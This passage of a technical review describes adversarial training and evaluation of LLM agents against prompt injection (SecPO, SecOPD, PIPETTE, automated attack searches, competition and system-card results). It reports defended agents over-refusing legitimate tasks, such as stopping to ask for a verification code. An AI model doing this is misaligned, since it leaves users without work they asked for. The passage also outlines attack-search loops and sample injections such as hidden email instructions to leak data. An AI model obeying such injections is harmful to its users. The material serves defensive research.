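$$L_{\text{SecPO}}=-\log\sigma(m_{\text{SecPO}}),\qquad m_{\text{SecPO}}=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid\tilde{x})}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid\tilde{x})}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}$$

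In the example, the original model might send a resignation letter once in 1,000 runs when the inbox contains no malicious email. The same reward then raises the odds of the reply from 999:1 to 99,900:1.

The proof that minimising this loss leads to the best model under the new penalty assumes unlimited data, unlimited model capacity, and preference labels drawn at random with probabilities that depend on the reward. Chen and colleagues point out that the actual training pairs have fixed labels. The derivation is a good reason to try the loss, but experiments have to show whether it works.

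### More weight where the injection does more

For a single example, DPO and SecPO push the weights in exactly the same direction, because the denominators don't depend on $\theta$. They differ in how hard they push. The size of the update is proportional to $\sigma(-m)$, so it shrinks as the margin grows, and the two margins are related by

$$m_{\text{SecPO}}=m_{\text{DPO}}-\beta\Delta,\qquad \Delta=\log\frac{\pi_0(y^-\mid\tilde{x})}{\pi_0(y^+\mid\tilde{x})}-\log\frac{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)}.$$

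The quantity $\Delta$ measures how far the injection shifted the original model from the safe answer towards the hijacked one. It is zero if the injection had no effect on the original model.

At the start of training, $m_{\text{DPO}}$ is zero for every example, so DPO gives them all a weight of 0.5. With $\beta$ at 0.1, SecPO gives an example with $\Delta=50$ a weight of 0.99, about twice as much. (A shift of 50 is not extreme, since these logarithms add up over every token of an answer.) Later in training, when the DPO margin for this example has reached 5, DPO's weight has fallen to 0.007 and the example has little further effect. SecPO's margin is then only zero, so its weight is 0.5, about 75 times as much. An example with $\Delta=0$ and the same DPO margin gets a weight of 0.007 from both methods.

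SecPO therefore keeps updating the model on attacks that worked well on the original model after DPO has nearly stopped doing so. When Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with each loss on the same data in the same order, DPO reduced the log-probability of the hijacked answers to about −400, and SecPO reduced it to about −700. Raising DPO's learning rate would not have the same effect, because it would enlarge the updates for all examples alike.

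### Searching for 240 attacks per example

The second weakness of Meta-SecAlign is that its training attacks are simple templates. Chen and colleagues replace them with attacks found by a search against the latest checkpoint. Their examples come from a public collection of short written tasks. Each example consists of a user's instruction and some accompanying data, and the injected instruction is borrowed from another task in the collection. For each batch, they proceed as follows:

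1. Start eight separate searches for every example, each from a different template, such as a claim of authority, a correction to the task or an appeal to urgency.
2. Insert the eight candidate injections into the data and run the current checkpoint on each.
3. Have a language model score every answer from 1 to 10 for how far it followed the injection, and suggest improvements.
4. Give the scores and suggestions to a second language model, which rewrites the eight candidates. Repeat until there have been 30 rounds, or 240 attempts.
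5. Keep the injection with the highest score, whether or not it fully succeeded.
6. Pair the original model's answer to the clean input with its answer to the attacker's task, and update the weights with the SecPO loss.

For the next batch, the search then runs against the updated model. This is the alternation in the training objective, with steps 1 to 5 used in place of the inner maximum. The 19,157 examples took about 4.6 million attempts, which was practical because the attempts for a whole batch ran at once. Training Llama-3.1-8B took 18 hours on 16 H200 graphics processors, plus calls to Google's commercial models to write and score the attacks.

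Chen and colleagues chose this kind of search because training a separate attacker by reinforcement learning, as OpenAI does, needs more computing power than most groups outside the large companies have. They also tried a faster method, in which the attack is a set of numbers fed directly into the model and adjusted to do the most harm. Training against these attacks, which no outsider could write, made the defender no more secure than the fixed templates did. In one version, it also lowered the score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, from 46.5% for the original model to 25.9%.

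### Reusing stored attacks

The 19,157 injections from this run can also be used to train other models. Chen and colleagues reused them to train Qwen3.6-27B, a model more than three times the size, along with safe and hijacked answers that Qwen had generated itself. Because this training didn't require a search for injections, it took only 7 hours on 8 processors, or 56 processor-hours, compared with 288 for the smaller model.

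Stored attacks don't change as the model trains on them. The search found these attacks by probing successive versions of Llama, so the set may lack attacks that exploit weaknesses specific to Qwen. PIPETTE also uses stored attacks, all collected from the original model before the defender's training begins. He and colleagues acknowledge that a single such pass can't reveal weaknesses that appear only in the hardened agent. They add that a second pass might be hard to start, because a new attacker would have few successes against that agent to learn from.

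*CoDeL* (Yang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by updating the defender in rounds while a second program keeps searching for injections that still get through. The program favours attacks that the defender notices too late, such as those that hide the attacker's goal in a plausible workflow and act on it several turns later. A fixed collection of blunt commands gives the defender no practice against these attacks.

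### What the search and the loss each contribute

Chen and colleagues tested the two changes by adding them to Meta-SecAlign one at a time. They attacked every version on 1,024 text tasks with three methods not used in training. Two of these, the genetic search and TAP, could try up to 800 injections per task, so the table gives ASR@800. For the third, PISmith, they trained a new attacker against each model and allowed it ten tries. Utility is the average score on six tests of science, mathematics and instruction following.

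| Model and training | Average utility | Genetic ASR@800 | TAP ASR@800 | PISmith ASR@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 46.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.7% |
| DPO, fixed templates | 47.3% | 89.1% | 84.6% | 95.1% |
| DPO, searched attacks | 47.1% | 29.2% | 31.9% | 23.5% |
| SecPO, searched attacks | 47.5% | 12.3% | 12.2% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, original | 88.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.1% |
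| DPO, fixed templates | 88.4% | 93.7% | 90.1% | 94.0% |
| DPO, stored attacks | 88.5% | 60.9% | 46.5% | 6.5% |
| SecPO, stored attacks | 89.1% | 13.3% | 12.5% | 1.8% |

The stronger attacks and the new loss both matter, and with 1,024 tasks the differences are far too large to be chance. On Llama, the stronger attacks accounted for most of the drop, cutting genetic ASR@800 from 89.1% to 29.2%, and the new loss then cut it to 12.3%. On Qwen, the new loss made the larger difference, cutting ASR from the 60.9% that remained after training on stored attacks with DPO to 13.3%. The loss may matter more when the attacks don't fit the model as well, but the two models also differ in size and family, so this comparison isn't enough to tell.

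The ablation doesn't include SecPO with the fixed templates under these three searches, so it doesn't show how much the new loss would achieve without stronger attacks. Other results from the paper suggest that the loss helps by itself. On AgentDyn's static attacks, Qwen trained on fixed templates had an attack success rate of 4.8% with DPO and 1.1% with SecPO.

Average utility across the six tests hardly changed in any version. Llama's scores on individual tests varied somewhat. Its score on school-level mathematics problems fell from 82.9% for the original model to 81.3% with SecPO, and its score on one instruction-following test dropped to 19.4% with DPO and searched attacks but was 23.7% with SecPO. None of these tests involves tools. Qwen completed 89.7% of AgentDojo's clean tasks before training and 90.7% after, a difference of one task.

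### Rewarding the whole run

Imitation and preference training both rely on answers recorded in advance, while reinforcement learning lets the agent learn from its own runs. He and colleagues use the same reward as OpenAI's defender, $(1-G)\,U$, which is 1 only if the agent completes the user's task without carrying out the attacker's. On clean tasks, the reward is $U$.

In the earlier table, this preserved more benign utility than imitation in all six comparisons, but it takes much more computing. PIPETTE trains its defender with 200 updates, each using six runs on each of 12 tasks, or 14,400 agent runs in total.

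The typical failure comes from giving one score to a run of many steps. An agent that obeys the injected email and sends the resignation letter gets 0, and so does one that ignores the injection but stops before writing the reply. The first needs to learn to distrust the email, while the second needs to learn to carry on with the task. After this kind of training, Llama-8B still completed fewer clean tasks than the original model on all three attack sets.

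A reward that leaves out the user's task does more harm. In *SecOPD*, Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B with a reward that depended only on whether the answer followed the injection. They used clean examples only to penalise the model for drifting from the original. AgentDojo utility fell from 92.8% to 82.5%. *CoDeL* instead gives separate rewards for safety, progress on the user's task and correct formatting. A reward for progress can score an agent that nearly finishes higher than one that gives up at the first email.

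### Scoring individual tokens

A hijacked agent often completes both the user's task and the injected one. Peng and colleagues describe a case in which the user asks for an explanation of biodiversity and the injected instruction is to end with an unrelated sentence about winter. Models trained with DPO and models trained with a single reward for the whole answer both explained biodiversity correctly and then added the sentence. Such an answer matches neither the safe nor the hijacked answer in a DPO pair, and a single reward penalizes the correct explanation along with the added sentence.

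Their method, SecOPD, scores each token separately. The model in training writes an answer $z_1,\dots,z_T$ to the injected input. The original model then reads the clean input and the same answer, and each token gets the advantage

$$A_t=\log\pi_0(z_t\mid x,\,z_{<t})-\log\pi_\theta(z_t\mid\tilde{x},\,z_{<t}),$$

where $z_{<t}$ is the answer up to that point. Suppose a word of the biodiversity explanation has probability 0.5 under both models. Its advantage is zero, and training leaves it alone. If the word that starts the winter sentence has probability 0.6 in the model reading the injection and 0.0001 in the original model reading the clean text, its advantage is −8.7, and training makes it much less probable. The strongest correction falls where the answer first goes wrong. Later words of the sentence probably get milder scores, since even the original model, shown the first half of a sentence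 about winter, would be likely to finish it.

Peng and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B with three objectives on the same 19,000 examples. Average utility here covers seven tests, one of which is AgentDojo:

| Training | Average utility | AgentDojo utility | PISmith ASR@10 | AgentDojo ASR, static attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 88.1% | 92.8% | 97.9% | 26.7% |
| DPO | 88.5% | 92.8% | 94.0% | 5.5% |
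| Whole-answer reward | 83.1% | 82.5% | 61.2% | 0.7% |
| Token scores (SecOPD) | 88.1% | 90.7% | 9.0% | 4.7% |

Token scores gave by far the best result against PISmith and left average utility unchanged. But when Chen and colleagues attacked the same kind of model with 800 attempts of genetic search, the model failed on 86.7% of tasks. Training SecOPD on their stored attacks instead of its original ones reduced this to 34.4%, so a good objective still needs strong attacks to train on.

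The method also has side effects that don't show up in an average. Peng and colleagues reviewed 46 mathematics problems that the original model solved and the trained one got wrong. Only four involved faulty reasoning. In 20 cases the model switched to an unrelated problem or garbled its final answer, in ten it stopped before finishing, and in 12 its answer was right but the grading program misread it. The training also teaches the model to reason as though the injection were not there, which would leave fewer signs of an attack for a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning.

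### How PIPETTE corrects the reward

PIPETTE combines a reward for the whole run with scores for individual tokens. It also trains the agent to make two checks before it acts. The agent first looks for any instruction or attempted change of task in the latest tool output, then verifies that each tool call it plans serves a goal the user authorised. Another language model grades both checks at every step, and the average grade earns the agent an extra reward. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* describes a defence that also relies on the user's task, because agents trained on a handful of hand-written attack templates generalise poorly to other attacks.

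To score the tokens, the system asks the agent's own model how probable each one would have been under two different pieces of advice. Both quote the injection. One, $z^+$, tells the agent to ignore it, and the other, $z^-$, tells the agent to obey it:

$$r_{\text{token}}(y_j)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_j\mid\tilde{h},z^+,y_{<j})}{\pi_\theta(y_j\mid\tilde{h},z^-,y_{<j})}$$

A token that is more probable under the first piece of advice than under the second gets a positive score. In the resignation example, the words of the out-of-office reply would score above zero, and the tool call that sends the letter would score below zero. Inserting any advice changes the prompt's format as well as its meaning, and comparing two pieces of advice in the same format is meant to cancel the effect of the format change. Unlike SecOPD, PIPETTE leaves the injection visible for both scores, so the agent can learn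 to recognise it and still use the genuine information around it.

The system subtracts the batch average from each score, limits the result to between −2 and 2, and adds a tenth of it to the run's advantage, so tokens within the same run can have different advantages. This correction changes a token's advantage by at most 0.2. If one run in a group of six succeeds, its advantage on the main reward is 2.24, so the outcome of the run still dominates.

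He and colleagues added the parts one at a time on Qwen3-4B, using PIPETTE's own attacks for training and ChatInject for testing:

| Training | ChatInject ASR | Utility under attack | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 46.19% | 31.90% | 61.86% |
| Whole-run reward | 3.57% | 45.48% | 59.79% |
| With the two checks | 2.38% | 56.90% | 60.82% |
| With the token scores as well | 1.43% | 58.10% | 64.95% |

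The whole-run reward accounts for nearly all of the security. The two checks raised utility under attack by 11 points over 420 attacked tasks, which is solid evidence that they help the agent keep working. The evidence for the token scores is weaker. They raised benign utility from 59 to 63 of 97 clean tasks, with one run per task. Llama-8B completed 40 clean tasks with the full method and 34 with the whole-run reward alone, compared with 39 for the original model. Both models ended slightly above where they started, but a difference of a few tasks could easily be luck.

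The complete method also worked on Qwen3.6-27B, where benign utility was 93.81% before training and 92.78% after. He and colleagues measured 84.54% for SecOPD on the same clean tasks, whereas Peng and colleagues had reported 90.7%. The agent's setup can evidently affect utility as much as the training does, so a utility figure is most useful when compared with that of the undefended model in the same study.

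### When the agent refuses legitimate work

Over-refusal occurs when something an agent reads looks suspicious, and the agent declines or abandons a task it should have completed. In an example from Dhouib and colleagues, a user asks an agent to change a password and to finish the task without further help. The site sends a verification code that the agent can look up with its tools. The original model finds the code and finishes the change, but a defended model stops and asks the user for the code.

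This pattern appeared after both imitation and preference training, in two families of models. The agents still used tool outputs as information, but became less likely to act on the guidance in them. This fits the imbalance in their training, which seldom rewarded them for following an instruction in a tool output.

The test that Chen and colleagues ran on two commercial models shows why the choice of benchmark matters. DTaP is a set of 1,838 attacked tasks in realistic settings such as customer service and finance:

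| Model | AgentDojo, clean | AgentDyn, clean | DTaP, utility under attack | DTaP, ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, original | 89.7% | 71.7% | 65.8% | 50.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, SecPO | 90.7% | 71.7% | 74.5% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.8% | 83.3% | 71.2% | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 93.8% | 70.0% | 58.2% | 2.2% |

Opus and GPT-5.5 tied on AgentDojo. On AgentDyn, Opus completed eight fewer of the 60 tasks than GPT-5.5, but only one fewer than the original Qwen. Chen and colleagues attribute Opus's shortfall largely to excessive refusals. On DTaP, Opus had the lowest attack success rate but also completed the fewest user tasks. Some of the DTaP differences may come from the harnesses, which varied between models.

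A model can also have high benign utility and still be easy to hijack. In the same study, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 95.9% of AgentDojo's clean tasks, two percentage points more than GPT-5.5. But with up to 800 attempts per task, the genetic search hijacked Gemini on 90.0% of the attacked tasks, compared with 11.3% for GPT-5.5.

SecPO's unchanged score on AgentDyn suggests its training did not make Qwen more prone to refuse. In one task, the user asked the agent to check the rating of the shoes bought that day and replace them if the rating was below 4.0. The trained model found a rating of 3.2, looked for another pair within the budget and bought one rated 4.4. The user had already said what to do, and the agent needed only a number from the shop. The password task is harder because the next step comes from the website.

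A loss that copies the original model's behaviour on clean inputs can preserve its ability to follow legitimate guidance in tool outputs only if the clean examples require that ability. *RAISED* therefore has the original model create suitable tasks, each with a small simulated world, tools, a request and a program that checks for success. The researchers steer it towards tasks where a tool output reveals a necessary next step or a way to recover from an error. The same model then solves the task and, in a separate call that doesn't include the user's request, writes injections for the tool outputs. The student receives both legitimate guidance and hostile instructions through tool outputs, and has to follow the guidance while ignoring the injections.

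SecPO's examples teach the agent a simpler behaviour, ignoring injected content altogether. Chen and colleagues assume that every input comes with a label telling the agent whether to trust it. A harder goal, which they regard as an open problem, is to follow an instruction in untrusted data only when it is consistent with what the user asked. They also warn that an instruction can be relevant to a task without being authorised by the user. For example, if the user has asked the agent to pay the month's bills, a forged invoice is relevant but not authorised.

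## Testing the new checkpoint

Training leaves the developer with a new checkpoint. It may resist attacks in general better than the old one, or it may only have learned the attacks it practised on, and it may have forgotten older lessons. Five tests help the developer decide whether to release it:

1. Replay the training attacks.
2. Replay older attacks that earlier checkpoints had learned to resist.
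3. Replay attacks from held-out classes.
4. Run a fresh adaptive attacker against the new checkpoint.
5. Measure benign utility and utility under attack.

The developer should run the old checkpoint through the same tests in the same harness. If the developer doesn't release the new agent, users keep the old one, so the difference between their scores matters more than either score. The developer should also decide in advance which results will block the release, because it is easy to explain away a bad result after weeks of work on a checkpoint.

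### Replaying stored attacks

Replaying the training attacks takes little effort and should come first. If the resignation email worked in 30% of runs on the old checkpoint and still works in 25% on the new one, the update has failed and the developer can stop testing. A large drop shows that the agent learned something about those attacks, though possibly only their wording. Each attack needs several runs, because one failed replay doesn't prove that training fixed anything. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reports that many attacks that had fooled a model failed when the researchers reran them on the same model.

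Rerunning older attacks shows whether the agent has forgotten how to resist them. OpenAI runs this kind of test for jailbreaks, and checked GPT-6 Astra against those it had found in previous testing periods. If an old class of attack succeeds more often against the new checkpoint, and further runs confirm the rise, the developer should block the release. Suppose an old class succeeds once in 200 runs on the old checkpoint and six times in 200 on the new one. If the two checkpoints were equally robust, seven successes would still split at least this unevenly against the new one about 6% of the time, so a developer who checks 50 classes may well see two or three such rises by chance. A split of one to ten or worse would happen only 0.6% of the time.

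Old attacks gradually stop being useful for measuring progress. OpenAI has retired two of its prompt-injection evaluations because recent models score nearly perfectly on them. Such evaluations can still detect forgetting, but they can't show that a new checkpoint is better than the last.

Attacks from held-out classes test whether the agent can resist kinds of attack it wasn't trained on. The developer has to hold out whole strategies, not just rewordings, and must not use them to make choices during training. If the developer trains ten checkpoints and releases the one with the best held-out score, those attacks have been used to choose the weights, and the score will make the agent look somewhat more robust than it is. Holding out an attacker model, as OpenAI does for half of its jailbreak prompts, is a weaker safeguard because two attackers can find the same strategy.

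If attacks from the trained classes succeed less often but attacks from the held-out classes don't, the agent probably needs more varied training attacks, though the new checkpoint may still be worth releasing. If attacks from a held-out class succeed more often than before, the checkpoint shouldn't be released. He and colleagues saw this happen with one family of attacks after they trained on RL-Hammer's narrow collection. Even a good result covers only strategies that were known when the test was built.

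### Why a low score on fixed attacks means little

All of these replays use static attacks, and a defence can do very well against static attacks while remaining easy to break. Chen and colleagues tested the same models with both static and adaptive attacks. In their static test on text tasks, they tried six injection templates on each of 9,160 examples and counted an example as hijacked if any of the six worked. Their adaptive test used the genetic search, with up to 800 attempts per task. They made a similar comparison on AgentDojo, with 949 combinations of user task and attack for the static test and 80 for the search.

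| Test | Original model | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, text tasks, static ASR | 98.1% | 1.8% | 1.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, text tasks, genetic ASR@800 | 100.0% | 89.1% | 12.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, AgentDojo, static ASR | 26.9% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, AgentDojo, genetic ASR@800 | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |

The two defended versions of Llama look almost equally secure on the static text tasks, and the difference appears only under the search. On AgentDojo, Meta-SecAlign cut the static attack's success rate by more than 90%, but the search still broke 63 of the 80 combinations, compared with 65 for the undefended model.

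An attacker with 800 tries will succeed by chance more often than one with six, which explains part of the gap. But PISmith did even better against Meta-SecAlign's version of Llama with only ten tries per task, after training against that model to learn which approaches still worked, which a fixed template can't do.

Many other defences have failed in the same way. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their developers' own tests. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For two defences that work by changing the prompt, success rates were as low as 1% with a benchmark's static attacks and over 95% with adaptive ones. Three of the 12, including Meta-SecAlign, had trained the model on attacks. In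 a competition with more than 500 participants, people succeeded in every scenario, while the static attack succeeded in none.

Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a great deal of computing power because they wanted to find out whether anyone could break these defences, not how hard it would be. Their results don't show that the defences are useless against an attacker with only a few hours. A developer who hopes to make attacks harder, as OpenAI does, also has to measure how hard they are, by reporting success rates for different numbers of attempts.

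### Attacking the new checkpoint afresh

Running a fresh adaptive attacker is the most informative of the five tests and usually the most expensive. The attacker has to search against the new weights, since attacks found on one checkpoint go out of date on the next. It should also work differently from the attacker that supplied the training data, as the attackers in Chen and colleagues' tests did. OpenAI's multi-turn jailbreak tests of Astra used held-out attackers that were quite different from those in training and could adjust their strategy after each answer. When an attacker had n attempts, the model passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of them.

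Running the same attacker on an undefended model helps show whether a low success rate comes from a strong defender or a weak attacker. In Chen and colleagues' text tasks, the genetic search and TAP hijacked the undefended models every time, so the SecPO models' much lower rates must come from their training. If a reinforcement-learning attacker can't start learning against a hardened agent, the developer can train it against the previous checkpoint first, then the new one.

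The test result is a lower bound on the agent's weakness, because a better attacker might find more. The developer should delay the release if the attacker does as well as it did on the old checkpoint with the same budget. An injection that reliably causes serious harm, such as leaking passwords, should also block the release, even if the average result has improved. But if the old checkpoint has the same weakness, withholding the new one doesn't protect anyone, and the developer needs a safeguard outside the model for both.

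### An early production case at Google

Google built adaptive tests into the development of Gemini 2.5. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that continuously runs a set of adaptive attacks against past, current and future versions of the model. Google DeepMind (2025) automated the search for weaknesses because searching by hand is slow and models change quickly.

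In the main scenario, a user asks Gemini to summarise some emails, and one of them contains hidden instructions to send private information to the attacker. The attacker doesn't know what the private information is, so it looks for a single injection that works across many made-up conversations. A program counts a success when Gemini produces a function call that would leak the right data. The success rate estimates how many users one email would compromise. ASR@800, by contrast, measures how often an attacker can eventually succeed by tailoring injections to one task.

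Google first tested defences on Gemini 2.0. When its attackers adapted to these defences, their success rate rose in 16 of 24 cases, according to SecurityWeek. Google then fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 on a large set of realistic scenarios containing attacks from the automated system, teaching it to ignore the hidden instructions and carry out the user's request. It tested the new model with adaptive attacks again. Shi and colleagues conclude that adversarial training can make a model harder to attack without noticeably harming its other abilities, but that it clearly isn't enough on its own. They tested the model without the additional safeguards in Google's products.

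### Checking that the agent still works

Benign utility falls if the agent has become too suspicious to do ordinary work, and utility under attack falls if it recognises an injection but then abandons the user's task. If an agent completes 90% of its clean tasks but only 60% of its attacked ones, and the attack success rate is 2%, successful attacks can account for only a small part of the 30-point gap, so the agent must be giving up or getting confused. Both measures also help in interpreting a low attack success rate, since a model's inability to follow instructions can be mistaken for security, as Shi and colleagues warn.

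Small losses of utility are hard to detect. If two checkpoints each complete about 90% of AgentDojo's 97 clean tasks, the difference between their scores has a standard error of roughly 4.3 percentage points, treating the runs as independent, so a real loss of three points could easily go unnoticed. Reducing the standard error to one point would take about 1,800 runs per checkpoint, or 19 runs of each task. Even then, the test wouldn't detect losses on kinds of work that the benchmark doesn't include. The developer should choose the largest acceptable loss before testing, and block the release if the new checkpoint's loss is larger.

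The test setup should match the product. Chen and colleagues ran all their AgentDojo tests with an option that repeats the user's request after the untrusted data. Repeating the request is itself a defence, so their scores apply to each model with that option, and a product without it might do worse.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker can often try more than once. If one attempt succeeds in scenario $s$ with probability $p_s$, and attempts are independent, the expected share of $S$ scenarios that fail at least once in $k$ attempts is

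$$\text{ASR@}k=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\left[1-(1-p_s)^k\right].$$

Suppose a developer measures an average failure rate of 0.05% per attempt. Every scenario might fail 0.05% of the time. Or one scenario in 200 might fail 10% of the time and the others never, which gives the same average. The two possibilities look identical after one attempt and very different after 1,000:

| Attempts per scenario | All scenarios equally weak | One scenario in 200 is weak |
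|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 39% | 0.5% |

For a given average failure rate, the share of broken scenarios is highest when all scenarios are equally weak. At the other extreme, if 0.05% of scenarios failed every time and the rest never did, the share would stay at 0.05% however many attempts the attacker made. An average failure rate of 0.05% could therefore mean that anywhere from 0.05% to 39% of scenarios are broken after 1,000 attempts.

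The developer still needs the average to predict how many attacks will succeed in total, for instance when a criminal sends one email each to a million people. The per-scenario figures show where those attacks will succeed. If one scenario in 200 is weak, the developer can find and repair it. Until then, an attacker who knows which scenario is weak needs only ten attempts on average to succeed, compared with 2,000 if the weakness is spread evenly.

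Averages over different kinds of attack hide similar differences. On DTaP, 7.6% of attacks overall succeeded against Chen and colleagues' version of Qwen, but the rate was 12.3% among the 481 cases in which the injected instruction closely resembled the user's task. In one of these cases, the user asked for a diagnosis and the attacker asked for a plausible but wrong one.

Real attempts are rarely independent. An adaptive attacker learns from each failure, so its success rate can rise faster than the formula predicts, while someone who resends the same email may fail every time for the same reason.

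### What a thousand successes allow

Suppose the new checkpoint resists 1,000 attacks out of 1,000. If its true failure rate is $p$, this happens with probability $(1-p)^{1000}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about 0.3%, so the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.3%. The rate could still be the 0.05% in the example, since an agent with that failure rate would resist all 1,000 attacks 61% of the time. To claim with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.05%, the developer would need about 6,000 trials without a failure.

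The choice of trials matters as much as their number. A developer could reach 1,000 trials by running ten scenarios 100 times each, but if one scenario in 200 is weak, ten chosen at random would include no weak ones 95% of the time. Running 1,000 different scenarios once each is better, but would still show no failures 61% of the time. The 0.3% limit also applies only to attacks like those in the test. If those attacks were all static, the limit doesn't rule out a surprise like the one with Meta-SecAlign.

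### When the grader is wrong

All of these rates depend on correctly recognising a successful attack. In Chen and colleagues' text tasks, each injected instruction has a witness word that should appear in the answer only if the model followed the instruction. The benchmark's official rule searches for this word, but it also matches the word inside longer ones, such as "cat" in "indicate". The researchers therefore judged each candidate answer with nine queries across three language models, and counted a success only if all nine judgements agreed. They also checked 1,024 outputs by hand. The word search produced 67 false alarms, while the nine-judgement rule produced none. Neither method missed a real success.

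False alarms matter more when the attacker has many tries, because one false alarm is enough to mark the whole task as hijacked. If a grader wrongly reported success on 0.1% of answers, a perfectly secure agent would appear to fail on 55% of tasks after 800 attempts each. By the same arithmetic as before, an audit of about 1,000 outputs can't exclude an error rate that low. In this case, if errors are independent, the false-alarm rate can't be much above 0.016% per answer, because the genetic search recorded a success on only 12.3% of tasks against the SecPO version of Llama.

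In a security test, missing a successful attack is more dangerous than counting a failed one as a success, and requiring nine judges to agree makes misses more likely. The audit found no missed successes, but this is weak evidence if few of the 1,024 outputs were real successes. When the attacker wants a particular action, such as sending a letter to the chief executive, a program can check whether the agent took it, which removes most of the judgement. Once successes are rare, a person can read them all. Nasr and colleagues checked their attacks by hand to make sure none had merely exploited the scoring.

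### What 464 people found

Besides automated tests, models also face human attackers in public competitions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* describes a three-week contest for $40,000 in prizes, which the security company Gray Swan ran with several AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded.

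The organisers wrote 41 scenarios: 18 for agents that call tools, 15 for coding agents and 8 for agents that operate a computer through its screen. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent messages, and the attacker tries to make the assistant mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave that email out of the summary. Participants could see the earlier conversation and the exact action they had to cause, but not which model they were attacking. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the action, and a language model then checked whether the agent's final reply kept the attack hidden from the user.

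Every model failed sometimes, with attack success rates ranging from 0.5% per attempt for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Opus failed in 13 of the 37 scenarios that remained after the organisers set aside four from a preliminary round, and Gemini failed in all 37. Opus faced about 12,000 attempts, or some 320 per scenario. If every attempt had had the same 0.5% chance of success, Opus would have failed in about 30 of the 37 scenarios, so its failures must have been concentrated in a minority of them. This may be partly because participants chose where to spend their time.

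The requirement to hide the attack lowers these figures. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and roughly half of those also passed the check on its final reply. Less than a quarter of Opus's harmful actions passed. A developer who wants to know how often an agent takes a harmful action needs the rate before this check is applied, since a leaked password is still leaked if the user finds out afterwards.

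Gemini 2.5 was the version Google had adversarially fine-tuned, yet attacks succeeded against it more often than against any of the other 12 models in the competition. It did worst when operating a computer, where 16.2% of attacks succeeded, compared with 8.9% when it was calling tools. Google's published tests concentrate on function calls that leak information, so its training may not have covered computer use well, although the competition results aren't enough to confirm this.

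Participants kept succeeding at a roughly steady rate against every model, with no sign that they were running out of ideas. The organisers call the success rates an upper bound on weakness to attacks of this kind, because participants knew more about the conversation than a real outsider would. That seems too strong, because the rates average over everyone's attempts, including early experiments that participants never submitted for grading, and GPT-Red did far better than people in OpenAI's replica of a public competition.

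The organisers also replayed a selection of the successful attacks on every model. Attacks that had worked on Opus succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models, while none that had worked on Qwen3 VL, an open model, succeeded on Opus. A static test made from attacks on weaker models can therefore make a strong model look invulnerable.

### What the system cards measure

Companies report many of these tests in system cards, the documents they publish about a model's abilities and safety. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, separates results by type of agent, number of attempts and whether safeguards were on. According to VentureBeat, a single attempt against an agent working through a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the success rate rose to 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If every scenario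 had been equally easy to break and the attempts independent, the rate without safeguards would have passed 85% after ten attempts and reached nearly 100% after 200. Some scenarios must have been much harder to break than others.

Digital Applied (2026) reports an adaptive attack success rate of 0.41% in coding for Claude Fable 5, released in June, down from 2.09% for Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. If that rate is the share of scenarios in which at least one of the 200 attempts succeeded, almost every scenario withstood attack. If it is the share of individual attempts that succeeded, and all scenarios are equally vulnerable, at least one attack would succeed in 56% of scenarios. Anthropic also reported that Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5, had the lowest attack success rate yet seen on a prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan.

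These results can't be assumed to apply to the newest models. Anthropic announced Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, and the outline in Mowshowitz (2026), *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, lists a section on prompt injection in agentic systems in the model's card. The figures for Gemini 2.5 are older still, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* now lists a card for Gemini 4 Argon, updated in October 2026.

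OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra gives both an average per query and a rate over repeated attempts. In GPT-Red's automated tests of indirect injection, the model withstood 99.79% of queries, up from 96.23%, which cut the failure rate by a factor of about 18. For direct injection, the share withstood reached 99.99%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) notes that tool outputs were also the weaker point for the previous model.

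The card's other result comes from Gray Swan, which ran 1,810 attacks from its 2026 competitions against Astra with safeguards on. Over 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated attack success rate was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This roughly threefold improvement is much smaller than the one in OpenAI's own test, though the two tests used different attacks. A uniform failure rate of 0.21% per query would give only 3% over 15 attempts. The competitions were held months before Astra's release, so the attacks could not have been tailored to it, and an attacker who studied the new model would probably do better.

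## How far the robustness carries over to unseen attacks

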